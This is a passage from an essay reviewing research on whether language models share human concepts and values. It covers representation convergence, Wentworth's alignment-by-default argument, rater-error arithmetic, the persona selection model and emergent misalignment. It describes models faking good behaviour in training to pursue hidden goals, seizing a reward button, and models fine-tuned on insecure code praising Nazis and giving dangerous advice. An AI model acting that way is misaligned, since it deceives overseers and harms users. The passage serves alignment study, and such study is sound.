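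To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's items so that they no longer matched the other's, and measured the similarity again. They repeated this many times to find what scores chance alone produces. After the correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from the global measures but survived in a local one, the fraction of each item's k nearest neighbours that two models share. For unrelated models and n items, this fraction averages k/(n − 1), or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 items, however large the models are. Models increasingly placed the same items near each other, even when one model processed images and the other text, but the distances between items largely did not converge.

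*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that correcting for picking the best score from many layers can itself remove a real trend, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the global and local measures differ in what they compare, as well as in scale. If only neighbourhoods converge, two models would probably sort familiar cases similarly, because each case has close neighbours that both models share. They might agree less about a case with no close neighbours.

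*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) suggests that some of the similarity between models has little to do with the world. Networks with random, untrained weights had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Two untrained networks of the same type probably look alike because both preserve much of the pattern in their input. That comparison used one of the global measures that Gröger and colleagues criticised, so the exact figures may not mean much. But the study also found that trained models agreed most in the layers that process the input, before the model arrives at an answer.

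*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested topic and meaning separately. Concepts from the same topic clustered together in three of the four models, but synonyms expressed in different wording did so reliably only in Mistral. This is what one would expect from models that mostly record which words occur together, but it fits poorly with the results of Xu and colleagues, whose best models often recognised the same object from different descriptions.

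*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures don't show that two models represent the same thing. Even perfect agreement between two models wouldn't show that they are right. If both were trained on newspapers with the same prejudice, they would be wrong in the same way about the people it concerns.

### Fifty actions

Researchers have done much less work on moral concepts. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) wrote descriptions of 50 actions, mostly small matters of fairness, for an early study, *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They asked 200 people how similar the actions in each pair were, and another 20 how ethical each action was. Of the 19 language models they tested, GPT-4 gave the similarity ratings closest to people's, with a correlation of 0.40.

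Many of the descriptions begin with "Refuse to" or "Demand", so a model that only matched words would put refusing to pay a taxi driver close to refusing to buy a jacket because it has no hood. Doc2Vec, an older method based on word patterns, had a correlation of 0.06 with people's ratings. GPT-4's correlation was 0.40, which is much higher but still modest. The comparison put GPT-4 at a slight disadvantage, because people rated how "similar" two actions were, while GPT-4 rated how "related" they were. Keeping a promise and breaking one, for example, are closely related but not very similar.

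Wynn and colleagues tested whether judging similarity as people do helps a system learn values. They simulated a learner that repeatedly chose one of ten actions and received a reward based on how ethical people had judged that action to be. The learner used a table of how similar the actions were to guess the reward for those it had not tried. For example, after getting a low reward for stealing a coin from a shopkeeper, a learner with a good table would also expect a low reward for cheating a taxi driver.

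When the researchers gradually corrupted the human similarity table, the learner earned less and chose more immoral actions. The correlation between how human-like the table was and the average reward was 0.89 across these tables, but only 0.24 across tables taken from real language models. GPT-3.5 had one of the least human-like tables, at 0.15, but its learner still did well. So human-like concepts help in this task, but how human-like a real model's table is explains little of how well its learner did. The raters were all English-speaking internet users from the United States.

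### From principles to cases

A person who understands curiosity can define it, recognise it in a story that never names it, and let it guide a choice. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the same internal representation for all three. They studied ten values, including equality, integrity, courage and curiosity, in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

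For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 abstract sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones. Zhang and colleagues obtained a short explanation of each sentence and had GPT-4o score every word in the explanation from 0 to 6 for relevance to the value. They trained a linear probe to predict those scores from a model's activations. They then applied the probe, without further training, to descriptions of events, such as children finding a hidden diary and spending hours deciphering it, and to the reasoning behind decisions. In all six models, probes gave higher scores to texts about their own value than to texts about the others. Three more advanced models, including GPT-5.2, also rated the events, and their ratings largely agreed with the probes' scores.

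Word matching could produce much of this result. Every abstract sentence about curiosity had to contain the word "curiosity", so the probe may have learned that word and the words that often appear near it, which plausibly include "hidden" and "deciphering". Barenholtz identified a character's emotion this way, using averaged word vectors. The comparison between values shows that the probes do more than detect talk about values in general, but a curiosity probe built from word associations would pass that test too.

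The interventions provide better evidence. Zhang and colleagues pushed the activations along the probe's direction:

x → x + αkw,

where x is the activation, w is the direction, k is a scaling factor and α sets how hard they pushed. With α positive, the models were more likely to judge an event relevant to the value and more likely to choose the action that expressed it. With α negative, they were less likely to do either. So the direction found in abstract text affects concrete choices. A push towards "equality" might still work by making any option with egalitarian wording more attractive. One could test for this with choices where the wording is misleading, such as an offer of "equal treatment" that in fact excludes somebody.

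The same pushes did not change the models' judgments about the abstract texts. This may be because almost all of those judgments were already close to 0% or 100%, which makes them hard to move whatever they are about. Judgments about events had more room to change, because Zhang and colleagues had removed the events about which a model was nearly certain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which seems more likely than their other suggestion, that abstract values act as stable anchors in the model.

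### Justice among triangles

In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały asked seven models to apply moral theories to a case the models had almost certainly never seen. They described a world of sentient shapes in which having fewer angles makes it easier to join the ruling council, and no shape chooses its number of angles. They asked the models how to make this world just according to John Rawls, and then according to Robert Nozick. Rawls held that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off and everyone has a fair chance at the better positions. Nozick held that any distribution is just if people acquired what they have fairly and exchanged it freely.

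A model that matched words would probably associate "fewer" with "disadvantaged", since most writing about inequality does. Two of the smallest models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, made this association and treated the triangles as the victims. Llama proposed giving priority to shapes with fewer angles. Qwen also attributed Rawls's principle about the worst off to Nozick.

QwQ-32B-preview, an early reasoning model, was the only one to recall, apply and reflect on both theories successfully. For Rawls, it raised the option of compensating the shapes with many angles, then cited the theory's allowance for inequalities that help the worst off. It wrote that a council of triangles and squares might be acceptable if its decisions improved the lives of pentagons and hexagons. This is hard to explain as word matching, because the model had to identify who was worst off in a world where the usual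 cues are misleading.

Its conclusion about Nozick is less impressive. One condition it gave for the system to be just was that "the initial acquisition of angle counts was just", but the shapes were created with their angles and never acquired them. The answer looks like Nozick's formula with "angle counts" substituted for "property", which a model could produce without understanding how the theory applies. Asghari and Biały concede that the philosophers' names and the pattern of relations in the question might have prompted some of the answers, though they don't think this explains the more creative ones. They used a single scenario and graded the answers themselves. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results probably underestimate current models.

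### Concepts with no name

All of these studies started with concepts that people already have. A probe for equality can detect equality, but it can't reveal that a model groups cases in a way we have no word for. The lens that Gurnee and colleagues used on Claude has a similar limitation, because it detects only items in the model's vocabulary. Published examples of human-like concepts are therefore a biased sample of what models contain, and the size of the bias is unknown.

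Statisticians had the same problem with factor analysis, a method of looking for hidden variables behind correlations. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes a 1984 complaint by Brian Everitt. Researchers would name a factor "verbal ability", for instance, and then treat it as real, though they had found only that certain test scores rose and fell together.

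One solution is to let a model sort the cases before people name the groups. *Asking without Telling* (2020) did this with two early language models, BERT and ELMo. The researchers trained a classifier to answer a yes-or-no question by first dividing the cases into several unlabelled groups. Some of the groups matched familiar categories, such as names of people. Others cut across the standard labels, for example by separating large numbers from small ones. People can still understand these groups once they see them, which is mildly reassuring. But the questions were about grammar and names, and a similar study of moral cases would be more informative than another probe for honesty.

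### Agreement that ends at the edge

Two concepts can agree on every ordinary case and still differ. One commenter in the discussion of Wentworth's project gave the example of land ownership. American law once held that a landowner controlled everything above the land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". Before aeroplanes, someone who took this literally would have agreed about every dispute with someone who thought ownership stopped at the treetops. Aeroplanes forced a choice between the two ideas, and the law changed so that landowners could not forbid flights overhead.

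This is a problem for Wentworth's claim that nearby natural concepts don't exist, at least for concepts that people devised for a purpose. A model's concept of consent or harm might likewise match ours in every test that uses everyday cases but differ from ours when technology creates a new kind of case. Some concepts don't even have a single human boundary for a model to match. Data from the psychology experiments that Shani and colleagues used show that people are often uncertain whether an item belongs to a category.

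### Whose concepts?

The main argument against calling human values natural is that people differ. Human brains are far more like each other than like a language model, yet cultures have developed different concepts for the same things. Traditional navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this, and some thought the third island was a refuge for emergencies.

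Concepts of relationships and obligations vary too. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, the computer scientist Been Kim describes the Korean idea of *jeong*, an attachment somewhere between liking and love. It is never romantic and only grows with time, and Kim says that explaining it would mean explaining a good deal of Korean culture. Wentworth has said that such differences are his main reason for doubting that human values are natural abstractions. A commenter on his project suggested that the concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, while the concept of justice also depends on our social instincts and on the accidents of evolution and history that produced them.

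A good reply to this is that models trained on text have to predict people, as *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?*, a question posted on an online forum, points out. Much of what people write is about betrayal, fairness and kindness, or is prompted by them, and it is hard to think of a simpler set of concepts that would predict it as well. A concept that is useless for predicting rocks and rivers helps predict text if enough of the writers use it. *Jeong* may not be natural in Wentworth's sense, but a model trained on a lot of Korean writing would predict that writing better if it learned the concept.

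This reply makes the third premise plausible even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is false, but only in the sense that a model learns different people's versions of a concept. To predict what everybody writes, it needs both Rawls's and Nozick's ideas of justice, and both a con man's and his victim's ideas of trust. Prediction gives it no reason to prefer one version over another when it acts. The reply also applies only to systems that learn from human writing. As AISafety.info points out, there are no data on generally superhuman systems, which might form concepts that aren't needed to predict human text.

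The reply is weakest for new kinds of cases, because a model learns a concept only as precisely as predicting its training text requires. A model trained on the law books of 1850 could have learned exactly how judges and landowners used the word "ownership", but it could not have learned from those books whether an aeroplane flying over someone's land was trespassing.

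## Why might shared concepts let human values extend to new situations?

Suppose a pretrained model has a concept of honesty much like ours. Post-training then only has to pick out that concept from the many the model already has and get the model to act on it, rather than teach it what honesty requires in every kind of situation. A few thousand examples might be enough. The model could then draw on everything it had learned about honesty from trillions of words, including what people say about passing off guesses as facts. That would cover the recipe card with no quantity for the flour, even if none of the examples involved a recipe. A model without the concept would have to work out a rule from the examples alone, and that rule might fail when the subject changed.

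In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth broke this hope into a series of steps and estimated their odds. In 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, he thought the whole series had only about a 10% chance of working.

### Wentworth's steps and his odds

The first step is the natural abstraction argument, which led Wentworth to estimate a chance of about 70% that a network trained for prediction has a simple representation of human values. The representation must be simple enough for later training to find.

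Developers then collect data on what people want and train the model on it, but any such data is only a proxy for what people want. *The Pointers Problem* points out that people want others to be happy, not just to look happy, but raters can reward only what looks good to them. In everyday life this seldom matters until someone tries very hard to make things look good, because most things that look good are good. *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) describes a factory that was rewarded for the total weight of its nails and ended up making nails more like lumps of steel. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a proxy stops being a good proxy once people optimise for it.

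Developers collect ratings as a proxy for human values, and Wentworth saw a possible way round the problem this creates. A pretrained network that already represents human values can score well by using that representation to predict the ratings, because people mostly approve of things that fit their values. If training stops there, the model has learned what the developers wanted it to learn.

This works only if the data are good enough for the model to learn that human values help predict the ratings, but too noisy for it to learn exactly how the raters produced them. If the model can learn how the raters produced the ratings, it can do better by predicting the raters, mistakes included. Wentworth conceded that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions. Assuming that the network has the simple representation, he gave this part of the chain a 10% to 20% chance. Multiplying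 by the 70% chance that the network has that representation gives 7% to 14%, which fits his overall figure of about 10%.

He expected most training objectives to miss the window, because even a little data would distinguish them from human values. Developers might still find one that works by trying many and keeping the models that seem to do what people want. But they would also keep any model that only appeared to do so, because nothing in the procedure would detect the deception.

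### How many mistakes does it take?

Suppose that training can attach an assistant's behaviour to one of two concepts, "honest" or "says what raters believe". We can measure how hard each concept is to pick out in bits, where every extra bit halves the chance that training favours it at the start. To use invented numbers, suppose "honest" takes 10 bits, about as many as choosing one item from a list of a thousand, and "says what raters believe" takes 25, because it involves the raters as well as the facts. With a difference of 15 bits, "honest" starts out 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times as likely as "says what raters believe".

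When raters know the truth, both concepts lead to the same answer. Such cases leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. The concepts come apart when raters believe something false. For example, raters who see only the finished recipe card may prefer a version with a plausible amount of flour that the assistant made up. Suppose that this rating has a probability of 0.95 if the ratings follow what raters believe, and 0.05 if they follow honesty. The case then favours "says what raters believe" by

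log₂(0.95/0.05) = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 bits.

| Cases where raters believed something false | Lead of "honest" in bits | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 33,000 to 1 for "honest" |
| 1 | 10.8 | 1,700 to 1 for "honest" |
| 2 | 6.5 | 91 to 1 for "honest" |
| 3 | 2.3 | 5 to 1 for "honest" |
| 4 | −2.0 | 4 to 1 for "says what raters believe" |

The fourth mistake reverses the preference. The reversal depends on the number of such mistakes, so collecting more data of the same quality makes things worse. If raters are wrong about one case in a thousand, 4,000 ratings will contain about four mistakes, and 40,000 about forty.

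Developers also can't offset a rating mistake by adding a case where the raters know the truth. If they show raters the original card, the raters will see that the flour is missing and reward the honest version. But because the raters now believe the truth, "honest" and "says what raters believe" both predict that rating, and the odds between them don't change. Apart from accidents, the ratings can only shift the odds towards "says what raters believe", and "honest" has only its head start from pretraining in its favour.

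Noise can help, as Wentworth suggested. If raters are so careless that the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, each mistake provides only 0.58 bits of evidence, and it takes 26 mistakes to reverse the preference. But careless ratings also make it harder to rule out other wrong concepts. Suppose "sounds confident" takes only 6 bits to specify, and so starts ahead of "honest". With the original probabilities, "honest" moves ahead after one case where raters recognize a confident falsehood, but with careless raters it takes seven such cases.

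The illustration shows that "a good objective", in the argument about values, must avoid predictable errors, even rare ones. A set of 10,000 ratings with a thousand random slips could leave "honest" ahead, because a random slip is equally unlikely under both explanations. But if the set had only ten errors, all due to false beliefs that the raters share, "says what raters believe" would be more than 27 bits ahead. To do outer alignment well, developers therefore have to remove the predictable errors, either by helping raters check answers or by leaving out questions that raters tend to get wrong. A more capable model can also detect subtler patterns in the errors, so data that were safe for one model may not be safe for its successor.

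Training a network only loosely resembles adding up bits, and nobody knows how many bits each concept really takes. The 25-bit figure is the most doubtful, because a model has to represent what different people believe, including what they get wrong, in order to predict text. It may therefore be able to pick out "what a typical rater would think" almost as easily as "honest". If that concept took 14 bits instead of 25, a single mistake would reverse the preference.

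### What success would be worth

Wentworth thought that if the chain did work, the result would be about as good as anyone could hope for, because the model would be pursuing a basically correct version of human values. People could then ask it to help design the next system, which matters because errors may grow from one generation to the next. For example, a system that only tries to look good to people would design a successor that is even better at that.

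Wentworth compared alignment by default with two other approaches, inferring a person's goals from their behaviour and imitating a person who has an enormous hierarchy of assistants. He thought the other two could at best produce an approximation of what people want, so alignment by default might be more promising than either if growing errors were the main obstacle. But nobody would know for sure whether it had worked, and he roughly halved his odds of success for the long term.

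Researchers could avoid the raters' mistakes if they found the representation of human values inside a network and aimed a system at it directly. Zhang and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they changed models' choices by pushing their activations towards values such as equality. Wentworth thought this approach was plausible for human values as a whole. His main worry was that researchers don't know what kind of thing they are looking for, so they might not recognise it if they found it.

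### Telling a preference from a mistake

The raters who approved the made-up amount of flour may have wanted a complete card even with an invented number, or they may have made a mistake. Their approval would look the same either way. Stuart Armstrong had earlier proved more generally that nobody can work out the goals of a possibly irrational agent from its behaviour alone.

An observer can't work out someone's goals from behaviour alone. A chess player who wants to win and always picks the best move for winning makes the same moves as one who wants to lose but is so confused that he always picks the worst move for losing. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help much, because the second description is the first with both the goal and the skill reversed. To choose between them, the observer needs some assumption that links behaviour to goals, which Armstrong calls a normative assumption.

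The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that this mattered in practice. When Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, he argued, it would be ridiculous to think Kasparov had been trying to lose. Armstrong replied that he had tried to lose at chess to his young daughter and failed, because she couldn't see the obvious move he had left for her. We can tell from context which explanation is right, but an observer has to know what the context means. For example, US dollars and Monopoly dollars are both colourful pieces of paper, and an observer couldn't tell from the paper alone that people will try hard only for the US dollars.

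Armstrong's *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* proposes that models have picked up the missing assumptions from human writing. Armstrong told GPT-3 that Kasparov, playing a computer for $700,000, had moved his queen to d3 when d4 would have been better, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did. When the opponent was instead his young daughter, whom he was trying to encourage, GPT-3 answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game.

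These are a few easy examples, and they don't show that pretraining alone is enough. A reader who repeated them got the same results from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, but the original version mostly gave creative but useless answers. The original may still have had the assumptions, since a text predictor can continue a question in many ways besides answering it. The examples do show that a model can apply such assumptions once it has been trained to answer questions.

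Armstrong attached two conditions to the proposal. Words such as "human" and "flourishing" must refer to the same things for the model as they do for us, and the model must extend them to new situations as we would. Some of his readers thought that a capable enough model would meet both. Others worried that a system told to "ensure human flourishing" might shift the meaning of "flourishing" to make the goal much easier to achieve. Using a separate model to interpret the words would remove some of the incentive to do this, but the system might then learn to fool that model. Another reader pointed out that people seldom write down their real goals completely or accurately, so a model that learns about goals from text learns from poor descriptions.

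Armstrong's proposal would help if developers applied it to the raters' judgments. A model that can tell a preference from a mistake could treat their approval of the made-up flour as a mistake. But ordinary post-training rewards whatever the raters approved, so a model that allowed for their mistakes would earn a lower score.

### Evolution had no concept to aim at

AI pessimists often compare training to natural selection. Selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people who learn this do not decide that contraception is wrong. They understand what selection favoured without adopting it as their own goal. Similarly, a model could understand what its developers rewarded and care about something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, use the comparison especially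 often.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith contrasts human evolution with the training of language models. Until recently no human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness (success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives), so natural selection could not have attached anyone's motives to it. Language models learn what "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" mean very early in their training. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, accepts that a model can know what these words mean without being motivated by them. He claims only that having the concepts so early makes them more likely to shape the model's motives.

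A commenter on the essay questioned whether "early" matters. If a network first learns one concept because it is easy, and a different one later turns out to predict the text slightly better, the network has ample opportunity to switch during training. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

This is a fair objection to the word "early", but Carlsmith's contrast with evolution doesn't depend on that word. The model only needs to have the concept of honesty when developers begin to reward honest answers, and a concept it still has after training on 15.6 trillion tokens is at least available. The objection is stronger when applied to post-training. Training is path-dependent when the order of learning affects the final result. If post-training isn't path-dependent, a long enough run could first tie a model's behaviour to "honest" and later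 to "says what raters believe", as in the illustration with bits.

Carlsmith also thinks that current models behave better than we would expect if their minds were alien. Simple methods have produced fairly good behaviour, including in situations somewhat unlike those in training. When models have behaved badly, they have mostly done so for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task. He complains that pessimists count incidents of bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard but don't count the absence of such incidents as evidence that it is easy. Even so, he thinks it quite plausible that models' real motives would seem strange if we could see them clearly.

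### Did language models answer an old worry?

For years, writers on AI risk described machines that grant wishes too literally. In a 2007 story by Yudkowsky, a man trying to save his mother wishes for her to be farther from the centre of a building, and a magical device throws her out of it instead of carrying her to safety. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that programmers would have to define a goal like happiness using terms from a programming language, and he thought doing this for a complete set of human values was hopelessly difficult. Ben Garfinkel was less convinced, pointing out in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* that engineers had already trained systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters, although nobody can specify precisely how to do either.

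Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 had largely resolved a worry raised by researchers at MIRI, who had said it would be hard to build a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones as people would. He said anyone could now describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it was good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. He distinguished this from merely understanding human values, because a system could understand them and still lie about them or say nothing. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that the whole alignment problem was easy.

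Yudkowsky and Soares replied in the comments on Barnett's post. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the complexity of human values mattered because developers have to get all of it into the system's goals, which is much harder than getting it into the system's knowledge. He compared progress on the easier problem to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Soares said that researchers at an AI company suggested in about 2021 testing whether language models had trouble with ethical questions, and that he predicted the models would have no more trouble with them than with other questions.

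Barnett and Soares both cite Soares's 2016 paper on value learning in support of their positions. Barnett quotes its statement that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Soares replied that he had warned in the abstract that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. Barnett considers the current arguments far more important than the old ones. A year later he restated his point more simply, saying that today's models usually do what people mean and don't pursue a badly worded instruction to a literal extreme.

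### Short descriptions of complicated things

One reader restated Barnett's argument in terms of message length, and Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. On this account, human values once seemed to be a tiny target that nobody could describe, but a program can now describe them roughly with a very short instruction to call GPT and ask what is good.

A sceptic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves part of the alignment problem. The comparison is only partly fair, because a stranger would know almost nothing about the decision and couldn't keep up with a fast system, while a language model inside the system could use everything the system knows and check every step. But the sceptic is right that a short description of good values doesn't make a system pursue them.

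A short description of the right goal also doesn't help much if the descriptions of wrong goals are equally short. As the discussion of Barnett's post showed, better knowledge of the world makes everything in it easier to pick out. In the illustration with bits, suppose that a better model shortened the description of "honest" from 10 bits to 5 and that of "says what raters believe" from 25 to 20. The difference would still be 15 bits, so four mistakes would still be enough to reverse the preference.

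There may also be many wrong goals. A model that has an unrelated goal and detects that it is in training may behave well so that it can pursue that goal later. It would get the same ratings as an honest model. Suppose each such goal takes 20 bits to specify, but there are 4,096 (2¹²) of them. Together they are as likely as a single 8-bit goal, which makes them four times as likely as "honest" at 10 bits. These numbers are also invented, and people disagree about how many such goals there are and how easily training finds them.

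This is one reason to think values are harder to teach than facts. In the same thread, a participant argued that reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs. A mistake about chemistry tends to cause other mistakes, so training for accuracy corrects it, but caring about the wrong thing doesn't make a system worse at chemistry. The reply was that developers can penalise whatever they like, so training can correct bad behaviour too. For instance, a model that learns "don't lie" too rigidly would be penalised for refusing to lie to a murderer, and so would learn a more refined rule. That works for behaviour that raters can see and judge correctly, but it doesn't distinguish a model that cares about honesty from one that behaves honestly only to score well.

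Some people doubt that knowing and wanting are so separate in language models. In the same discussion, Stephen McAleese noted that developers often start from a pretrained language model when they build a reward model, the network that learns to predict ratings and then supplies the rewards. The reward model should therefore contain whatever the language model had learned about human values. This is close to Wentworth's idea and has the weakness he described. Developers train the reward model to match the raters' judgments, so it may learn their mistakes too.

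### Good enough for what?

Soares's main objection to Barnett was that the hard part of specifying values is finding a concept that stays good when a very capable system optimises for it as hard as it can. GPT-4 can tell you to call an ambulance when your friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, but Soares thinks that answering everyday moral questions like this as well as a person does is little evidence of having such a concept. He predicted trouble for anyone who located GPT-4's concept of "moral" and told a powerful agent to push the world in that direction.

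Barnett answered that GPT-4 could do this nearly as well as ordinary people. Soares didn't dispute the comparison, but he thinks ordinary people can't do it either, at least not directly. Nobody can write down what the far future should be like, because what people value depends partly on how they would reflect and change their minds. Careful people could instead have a system aim for the outcome of that reflection. But if the system consulted a language model's imitation of human reflection, small flaws in the imitation could lead to very different conclusions. Barnett asked him to name something people could do that models wouldn't soon be able to do. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect near-future models to come up with the idea of deferring to what people would want on reflection.

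Barnett had hoped that developers could connect a function for human values directly to an AI. In a later exchange about the wishing story, Yudkowsky objected that the function must exist somewhere in the physical world, perhaps as a person pressing a button. He argued that a capable system that experiments will discover that it can also get rewards by drugging the person or seizing the button. Barnett replied that people could probably keep control of the supervision, since checking an answer tends to be easier than producing one and other AI tools could help. They therefore disagree partly about whether a system can learn to exploit the mistakes of raters, like those in the illustration with bits, faster than people can correct them.

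The concepts that developers most need may also not be human concepts at all. One commenter argued that a sane plan would give a superintelligence values such as corrigibility (accepting correction, including being shut down) or having little impact on the world, and that these values aren't in the training text because people don't have them. Another commenter answered that people do write about them, and that corrigibility is mostly an elaboration of "keep doing what these people say". A model can learn a concept from discussions of it. But people have written much less about accepting shutdown than about honesty, and hardly any of that writing describes someone living by that value, so the model's concept of it is likely to be less precise.

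Vojta Kovarik took a position between the two sides. Kovarik thinks that current language models do care about our preferences, but that the difficult part was always getting powerful systems to care robustly. Such a system could have no goals that competed with our preferences, such as predicting accurately, and would have to extend those preferences correctly instead of merely seeking approval. It would also have to keep doing so under much stronger optimisation. One result that would change Kovarik's mind is a model that nobody can talk into breaking its rules, without extra filters on its inputs or outputs.

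How good a concept has to be depends on what a system does with it. Carlsmith accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that a system optimising the long-term future for slightly wrong values would produce a world that people consider worthless, but he doesn't think developers should build one. He wants models that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to seize power, and he thinks somewhat flawed concepts may be enough for that. An image classifier can be reliable enough for everyday use without agreeing with people about every picture of a cat. The models would still need to turn down every real opportunity to go rogue, including the first one that mattered, and Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to depend on this if they are smarter than us and have strange motives.

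## Does training make a model act on a concept it understands?

A model can understand concepts such as honesty and harm without acting on them. Schneier (2026), in *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior*, quotes a paper in which several open reasoning models became more willing to carry out harmful requests after extra training only on mathematics or code, even though they recognised that the requests were harmful. The argument that learned concepts can carry human values into new situations therefore needs an account of how training connects what a model knows to what it does.

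### What sort of character would say this?

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a network has to model the people in stories, speeches and online arguments to predict the text. They gave a base model the opening of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. A network that can do this can continue text in the voices of many different characters, including kind, spiteful, competent and foolish ones.

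Post-training then uses dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. On this theory, each example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If the user writes x and the Assistant replies y, training gives more weight to characters who would have replied that way and less to those who would not. Treated as an exact rule of probability, the new weight on a character c is

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) · P(y | x, c).

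Suppose the examples contain wrong answers to medical questions, and only three characters are possible. A knowledgeable and caring one gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, an ignorant one 30%, and a malicious one 50%. With these invented numbers, the weights on the three characters change quickly.

| Wrong answers in training | Knowledgeable and caring | Ignorant | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 2% | 1% |
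| 1 | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| 2 | 2% | 41% | 57% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 30% | 70% |

An ignorant character might behave decently on every subject except medicine, while a malicious one would also give bad advice about money. How far the damage spreads therefore depends on which of the two the examples favour. If the user had asked for a wrong answer, say to use in a quiz about medical myths, all three characters would have given one, so the formula would leave the weights unchanged.

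The theory suggests that developers should ask what kind of person would give a reply, as well as whether the reply is acceptable. For example, an assistant that has to keep its instructions confidential could tell the user that it has no instructions, or that it can't discuss them. Both replies keep the instructions confidential, but Marks and colleagues would train only the second, because the first is a lie and training the model to give it would favour characters who lie. A rater who rewarded the made-up amount of flour on the grandmother's recipe card would likewise favour a character who bluffs, and that character would presumably bluff about other things too.

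### The evidence and its limits

Some of the evidence for the theory comes from behaviour that no developer would have trained on purpose. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reply with a thought about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. Other evidence comes from models' activations, where Lu and colleagues found a direction in 2025 that tracks how strongly a model expresses the Assistant character. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

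Marks and colleagues do not claim that the theory explains everything an assistant does. They note that researchers may find it easier to interpret representations left over from pretraining than ones created by post-training, which would make the evidence for the theory look stronger than it is. Some behaviour also doesn't resemble that of any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said yes in its private reasoning, said no in its answer, then apologised and said yes. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network portraying the Assistant badly, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water might write a character who gets it wrong. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because humanlike behaviour counts as evidence for it and any other behaviour can be explained as a poor portrayal.

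The exact formula also can't be right. It implies that a model trained on thousands of wrong answers would almost certainly be malicious, but such models behave badly only some of the time. Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't fully support the strict view that post-training only reweights the characters from pretraining. Their looser claim, that narrow examples change behaviour by changing the implied character, is testable.

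### Insecure code

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on subjects unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming. In every example the assistant supplied code with a security hole and didn't mention it. The resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

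They also trained models on two control sets, one with the same requests but secure code, and one with the same insecure code but users who asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Neither set produced broad misbehaviour in the original tests. Since the second set contained the same insecure code, the code alone can't explain why the misbehaviour spread. Betley and colleagues suggested that when a user asks for insecure code, writing it need not imply that the assistant has bad intentions.

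In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the comparison between secure and insecure code with four models. They asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
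| Qwen3 | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5 | 89 | 84 | 54 |

Training on insecure code lowered every model's score by at least 25 points. But training on secure code also lowered Qwen3's score by 11 points, about a third of its drop with insecure code, so some of that drop came from the extra training itself.

Other studies report the share of answers that are misaligned. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) follows a common rule and counts an answer as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The figures depend heavily on such choices. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the figures vary with the questions, the grader and the cut-offs, and that a loss of ability can be counted as bad values. They tested eight models on 13 training sets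 and found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

### Finding the villain

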